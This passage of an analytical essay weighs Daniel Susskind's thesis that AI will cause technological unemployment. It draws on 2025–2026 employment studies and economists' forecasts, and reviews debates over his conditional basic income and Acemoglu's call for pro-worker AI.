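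They found no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, and more experienced workers show no comparable gap.

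Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more go. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, but held steady or grew where they use it mainly to complement their own work.

This resembles Susskind's two forces at work, but it could have other causes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates started rising in March 2022 and before ChatGPT came out. The brief also mentions overhiring during the pandemic and the spread of remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He and his co-authors point out that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that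 it remains when they control for interest rates and remote work or leave out technology firms.

They also admit that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In the national survey used by *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), young people in exposed jobs fell behind other groups, but their number hardly changed.

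*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. It uses American survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI use was widespread. Unemployment among new graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result. Both studies can be right, because someone who fails to get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop and not count as unemployed.

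If AI is responsible for the gap, the gap fits both the frictional unemployment that Susskind expects for now and his critics' view that the economy as a whole keeps creating jobs. It would become evidence of a structural shortage of jobs only if experienced workers also began to lose out and other occupations stopped absorbing them.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected from October 2025 to February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate prediction and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people.

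The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, reports that in that scenario the economists expected the share of American adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or ten million jobs, to AI.

Half of that fall is 3.8 percentage points, or about 6 percent of the workforce, well short of the 15 to 20 percent without well-paid work that Susskind gave as an example of serious trouble. But the economists were very unsure, and their 80 percent range for 2050 went down to 45.5 percent. If AI again accounted for half of the fall, it would have removed nearly 14 percent of the workforce. That is close to Susskind's figure, which also includes people in badly paid jobs.

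Susskind put the study on the reading list for his April 2026 lecture. It offers him some support, since even economists who expect slow change do not rule out large losses. But it supports his critics more, because the typical economist expected most people to keep working even alongside machines that could do nearly everything. Karger and his co-authors found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not by itself settle the argument.

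### Pay before jobs, and what would count against the thesis

Susskind's main reply to the employment figures is that people are counting the wrong thing. In *Automation Anxiety*, he says there are few signs that AI is dramatically affecting the number of jobs. But he defends the Luddites by pointing to other effects of machines in the Industrial Revolution. Most people were not put out of work, but pay suffered, the quality of work declined, weaving and other crafts lost their status, and a few businessmen gained great wealth and power. He sees signs of similar changes today.

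American hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by about 3.7 percent, so real pay fell even with unemployment at 4 percent. This seems consistent with Susskind's account, but inflation can outrun wages for many reasons. If machines were the cause, pay should have fallen most in the jobs most exposed to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment had come through employment and not base pay, the opposite of the order Susskind describes. This does not refute him, because their measure leaves out bonuses and shares and they can't observe status or power, but it means he can't assume that pay will fall before employment does.

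The reply also makes his thesis harder to test. Susskind can point to a lack of work if unemployment rises, or to the declining quality of work if unemployment stays low and pay falls. If employment and pay both hold up, he can say that the shortage has yet to arrive.

Economists have generally left the term "technological unemployment" vague. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) reviews all 153 articles that use the term in twelve leading economics journals, along with dozens of textbooks, and finds that most definitions are short and imprecise. Some economists apply the term to workers in a single occupation, others only to a rise in the overall unemployment rate. Economists also leave open whether the unemployment must be permanent. The same data can therefore confirm or refute a claim of technological unemployment, depending on the definition. Küsters and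 Schneider propose that definitions specify a time span and a scale.

Even if AI caused the fall in hiring in the payroll study, whether technological unemployment has begun depends on the definition. The term could cover a few years of losses among young workers in certain occupations, or it could require a lasting rise in unemployment across the economy. Susskind's distinction between frictional and structural unemployment concerns why people lack work, so it doesn't specify how long the losses must last or how widespread they must be. The distinction may mean little to people who are out of work, as Susskind said in his February lecture, but a test of his thesis depends on it.

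Susskind has not committed himself to a date or a threshold, and until he does, his critics can't say exactly what would prove him wrong. His rough timetable and his example of 15 to 20 percent could be used to make the thesis testable. It might predict, for example, that by 2045 at least 15 percent of working-age people who want a job will be unable to find one that pays a living wage, even if they have the right skills and live in the right place. This prediction would fail if machines could by then do most tasks more cheaply than people but employment and typical pay had held up. It would also fail if machines had stopped advancing, though that would count against task encroachment and not against his account of how encroachment affects demand for human work.

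## The dispute over conditional basic income and redistribution

Several reviewers admired Susskind's account of what machines may do to work but thought much less of his remedy. He argues that if jobs stop distributing income adequately, only the state can do it. His "Big State" would tax people who still earn or own a great deal and share the money with those who don't, through a conditional basic income (CBI). It would not plan production as governments tried to do in the twentieth century.

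### What recipients would get and give

A universal basic income (UBI) is paid to everybody without conditions. Susskind would pay only members of a community who contribute to it. People with jobs already contribute through their work and taxes, and anyone who can't do so would have to contribute in some other way. Communities would decide what counts as a contribution. Susskind's suggestions, quoted from his book in *Daniel Susskind A World Without Work* (Willmore, 2020), include cultural and intellectual work, caring for others and teaching children. People without paid work would divide their days between activities they choose and activities their community requires.

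Unemployment benefits often have conditions too. But as strategy+business's *A brave new workless world* points out, existing welfare schemes aim to nudge people back to work, which doesn't help if there is too little work. Under a job guarantee, the state addresses the shortage by creating and paying for jobs that the market would not provide. Under the CBI, people must also do something in return for money, but it need not be a job.

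To pay for this, Susskind proposes a top income tax rate of up to 70 percent, higher taxes on capital gains, companies and inheritances, and a general wealth tax, according to Forbes' *Review Of ‘A World Without Work’ (Part 2)* (2021). He also wants a Citizens' Wealth Fund, through which the state would own valuable capital on everyone's behalf. He gave Fitch two precedents, Norway's trillion-dollar fund and a $60 billion one in Alaska.

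Suppose, for illustration, that the payment is 30 percent of average income per adult. Paying it to every adult would cost 30 percent of national income. But if four-fifths of adults still work and, as a group, return their payments in extra tax, the net transfer to the remaining fifth is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent of national income. If half of all adults lacked work, the net transfer would be 15 percent. A UBI of the same size would cost about as much, so saving money is not the main reason for attaching conditions.

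Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of Boston Consulting Group, doubted that the gains from machines would go only to their owners. In *Book Interview*, Carlsson-Szlezak (2020) pointed out that automation has made cars cheaper and better without making carmakers hugely profitable. Susskind admitted that his book had not discussed falling prices systematically, but replied that education and health care have become more expensive, particularly in the United States, and that low prices are little help to people without enough income. The second point is stronger because low prices can't replace lost income, though they do make a small income go further.

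### Why attach conditions

Susskind attaches conditions because of what he calls the contribution problem. He thinks social solidarity comes partly from the feeling that everyone who can contribute is doing so. A UBI would share out income, but he fears it would weaken solidarity because some able people would visibly give nothing back. He quoted the political theorist Jon Elster to Fitch. Elster says most people think it unfair "for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others".

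He also argues that unpaid contributions can be large. About 15 million people in Britain volunteer regularly, half the number with paid jobs. One estimate values their work at £50 billion a year, about the same as the energy sector.

Susskind called the harm to solidarity "my theory" when he spoke to Carlsson-Szlezak, and it is plausible but not established. It is most plausible where only a minority of people don't work. Elster's complaint makes less sense if machines do most of the work, because people without jobs would then live largely off what the machines produce. The machines' owners might not work either, and they could ignore Susskind's conditions because they wouldn't need the payment. The Citizens' Wealth Fund raises a similar difficulty, because citizens who own part of the country's capital would be receiving a return on their own property, and shareholders don't usually have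 to volunteer to receive their dividends.

### Who belongs, who decides and who checks

Few reviewers discuss the scheme in detail, and Inside Higher Ed complains that Susskind's case for it is too brief to answer likely objections. Willmore's review is the most thorough. He suspects that Susskind dislikes a UBI mainly because he takes "universal" too literally and imagines visitors arriving to collect the money. Willmore points out that Canadian provinces provide universal health care, but only to citizens and permanent residents who spend at least six months of the year there, and a UBI could have similar rules.

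Willmore is right, so the need to define membership is no reason to prefer a CBI. But his point doesn't affect the contribution problem, which is Susskind's main argument. Somebody would also have to decide how soon a migrant becomes a member. According to Inside Higher Ed, Susskind thinks conditions would guard against nativism, presumably because people accept newcomers more readily if they see them contributing. But a hostile community could choose conditions that newcomers would struggle to meet.

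Willmore then asks why a society with plenty of goods and too few jobs should force anyone to do community service. He compares the idea to the English poor laws and workhouses, whose results Dickens made famous. Susskind had already partly answered this, because his conditions are meant to preserve goodwill between those who work and those who don't. But this works only if the required activities are worth doing, since taxpayers are unlikely to feel much solidarity with people whose tasks exist only to keep them busy.

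Carlsson-Szlezak objected that a CBI would be quite different from volunteering because somebody else would define what is meaningful. Susskind agreed that people could not spend all their spare time as they saw fit. His agreement weakens the argument from volunteering, because the 15 million volunteers chose to help and might do it less willingly, or less well, if their income depended on it.

In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, Susskind discusses the principle behind this objection, liberal neutrality, which holds that the state should not favour one idea of a good life over another. The liberal philosopher John Rawls thought meaningful work important but left it off his list of the goods that a just society distributes, because including it would have favoured one source of meaning over others. Susskind replies that Rawls assumed the labour market would offer everyone a suitable variety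 of work. If there isn't enough work for everyone, Susskind argues, the state can't remain neutral.

This reply does not justify the CBI. A shortage of work means not everyone can look for meaning in a job, but the state could pay people a UBI and let them look for it wherever they liked. That would be more neutral than paying people for some activities and not others. Susskind also argues that governments already shape leisure, for example by keeping museums free and making sure children learn to swim. But those policies give people more to choose from, whereas a CBI would withhold income from people whose activities didn't qualify.

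The reviewer in Forbes called Susskind's diagnosis a "tour de force" but the CBI "utopian". He or she thought the programme depended on an honest and competent bureaucracy, and compared the likely result to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with inefficiency. When Carlsson-Szlezak questioned his trust in the state, Susskind said he wanted the state to distribute income, not run the economy. That answer suits a UBI better than a CBI, because judging whether each person has done enough to deserve a payment is harder than sending everybody the same sum.

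Critics of conditional benefits, though not writing about Susskind, add that conditions are expensive to police and can exclude or stigmatise people in need. Suppose a woman says she spends her days caring for her father. If officials take her word for it, the condition means little, but sending inspectors costs money and intrudes on the family. People who are ill or struggle with forms may lose the payment even though they have contributed. Susskind could loosen the rules to avoid this, but looser rules would do less to reassure taxpayers that everyone is contributing.

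### Acemoglu's "fantasy" and Susskind's reply

Acemoglu makes a different objection, that society should try to avoid needing so much redistribution. In *Redesigning AI*, a 2021 Boston Review forum, he called for policies to steer AI towards helping workers. According to MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*, he argued that current AI development automates too much work and neglects human productivity. He also wrote that building shared prosperity "predominantly on redistribution" was "a fantasy".

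Replying to Acemoglu in the same Boston Review forum, Susskind pointed out that redistribution would have to be the main source of prosperity only if most people depended on it, and that Acemoglu did not expect AI to make most people redundant. Susskind thought it more likely that a sizeable minority would lack work, and asked whether redistribution could support them.

In the invented example, supporting a fifth of adults takes 6 percent of national income, which is a large but not unrealistic sum. Susskind's reply therefore rebuts the sentence he quotes. It defends his own position less completely, because he also expects machines to lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. If many of them needed support too, the cost would be higher and fewer people could pay it.

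Susskind then took up Acemoglu's comparison with climate change. Governments try to limit warming, but they also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. Acemoglu had admitted that redirecting AI would be difficult, yet he offered no plan in case it failed. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call a UBI "defeatist", because adopting one means accepting a future that better choices about technology could prevent. Susskind's argument is stronger, because a government can plan for failure while trying to succeed. The charge of defeatism would be fair only if preparing for less work took money or political support away from the effort to redirect AI.

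Acemoglu replied to his respondents at the end of the forum.

### Whether people need jobs to have a purpose

Susskind suspected that Acemoglu resisted planning for less work because he thought people needed jobs for more than money. Acemoglu had written that without "meaningful employment" most people would lack a "viable social purpose". Autor makes a similar argument in the general debate. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Mounk summarises it as the view that a cheque can't compensate workers for lost dignity.

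Susskind replied with survey figures. In the United States, 53 percent of workers said they were "not engaged" and another 13 percent said they were "actively disengaged", while only about half said their job gave them a sense of identity. He adds in his 2023 paper that almost 40 percent of British people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. In a survey of 17 rich countries, 25 percent of adults mentioned their job when asked what gave their life meaning. He admits that this result can be read more favourably, since work was among the three most common answers in 12 of those countries.

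These figures show that many people get little meaning from their jobs, but not that they would be happy without work. Evidence about unemployed people is more useful on that question, and Susskind reports it fairly. In the 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the flax mill had closed and three-quarters of families had nobody in work. People grew apathetic, borrowed fewer library books and walked more slowly. Later studies found that losing a job greatly reduces people's satisfaction with life, even after allowing for their lost income.

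Susskind answers that researchers found all this in societies built around work. If most adults had no job, people might find meaning in whatever they did instead. That is possible, but it doesn't fit the case he put to Acemoglu, in which only a sizeable minority lacks work. Most people would still have jobs, and those without might feel much as unemployed people do now. Susskind can't easily assume that only a minority lacks work when he argues that redistribution is affordable, and then assume that most people do when he argues that life without a job would be bearable.

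The evidence from unemployment may even support Susskind's conditional basic income over a universal one. If people without jobs suffer partly because they feel useless, recognised unpaid work might help them. But they and their neighbours would have to respect the work, and Susskind has no evidence that they would respect compulsory activities.

He also argued that Acemoglu's view of work implies a more radical policy than Acemoglu had proposed. If people can find purpose only in jobs, and the market can't supply enough of them even after governments adjust taxes and regulation, the state should create the rest through a job guarantee. Susskind thought this less extreme than it sounds, because seven of the world's ten largest employers were already state institutions, and many nurses, carers and social workers, whose tasks are among the hardest to automate, work for the state.

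This is a serious objection to Acemoglu, but a job guarantee has the same weakness as the conditional basic income. Nursing gives people a purpose partly because patients need nurses. A job that exists only because its holder would otherwise be unemployed may not give that person a purpose. Keeping people in ordinary jobs is not always enough either. Susskind notes that closer surveillance and unpredictable shifts can take the meaning out of the work that machines leave to people.

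In the 2023 paper, Susskind declined to take a side on UBI. He argued that supporters of a UBI and of a job guarantee disagree less about economics than about whether people can find meaning outside work.

### Redirecting AI, from 2023 to 2026

Susskind (2023) said in the IMF podcast *Daniel Susskind* that encouraging technologies that complement workers would put fewer livelihoods at risk. In Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an online discussion with Acemoglu that April, he said he advocated redirecting AI in this way but doubted that governments could do it.

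One of his doubts was practical. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said it was often hard to know in advance whether a technology would help workers or replace them. Engineers might build a system to help doctors spot skin cancer, and it might become so good that the doctor gets in the way. His other doubt was political. Governments have known for decades how to encourage cleaner technology, but many people think they have done too little.

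Acemoglu agreed that some effects were unpredictable but said that others were obvious. For example, he said, software that helps teachers see where a pupil is struggling is better for teachers than software that replaces them, yet the first kind attracted a trivial amount of money by comparison. He also drew the opposite lesson from climate policy, saying that without investment in solar, wind and batteries, the world would be facing three degrees of warming instead of still debating whether it could stay within 1.5. He expected mistakes but said he would welcome them.

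Acemoglu's examples are a good reason to try, since a policy can be useful even if policymakers can't predict every result. But they don't resolve the difficulty Susskind raises. The teaching tool complements teachers only until it can do the rest of the lesson, and a subsidy can't prevent that unless governments are willing to hold back the technology as it improves.

Acemoglu also came a little closer to Susskind on redistribution. He wanted technology leaders to publish their predictions and to agree in advance to a wealth tax, aimed especially at their own industry, if AI's effects on inequality proved worse than they hoped.

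He did not think the problem was near, and expected no massive effects on work within two years. He also said AI's future was much more uncertain than experts admit, which must apply to his own forecast too. Susskind likewise told Fitch in 2020 that the time for a basic income had not yet arrived and that education mattered more for the next couple of decades, though he gave Carlsson-Szlezak a shorter period that year, "the next decade or so".

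In July 2026, Acemoglu (2026) again called for "pro-worker AI" in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*. In the notes for his April 2026 lecture, Susskind concentrated on what would happen if work ran short anyway. In his view, people would need income, a way to contribute and a source of meaning, and society would have to restrain the political power of large technology companies. Both economists now think governments should try to steer AI, but Acemoglu focuses mostly on preserving good jobs, while Susskind wants to work out how people could live well if that fails.

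They do not have to settle how likely failure is before acting. Acemoglu's idea of agreeing on the response in advance would also suit Susskind's scheme. A government could legislate now for a basic income that begins only if employment or typical pay falls below a stated level. People who expect that never to happen would give up little by supporting the law.
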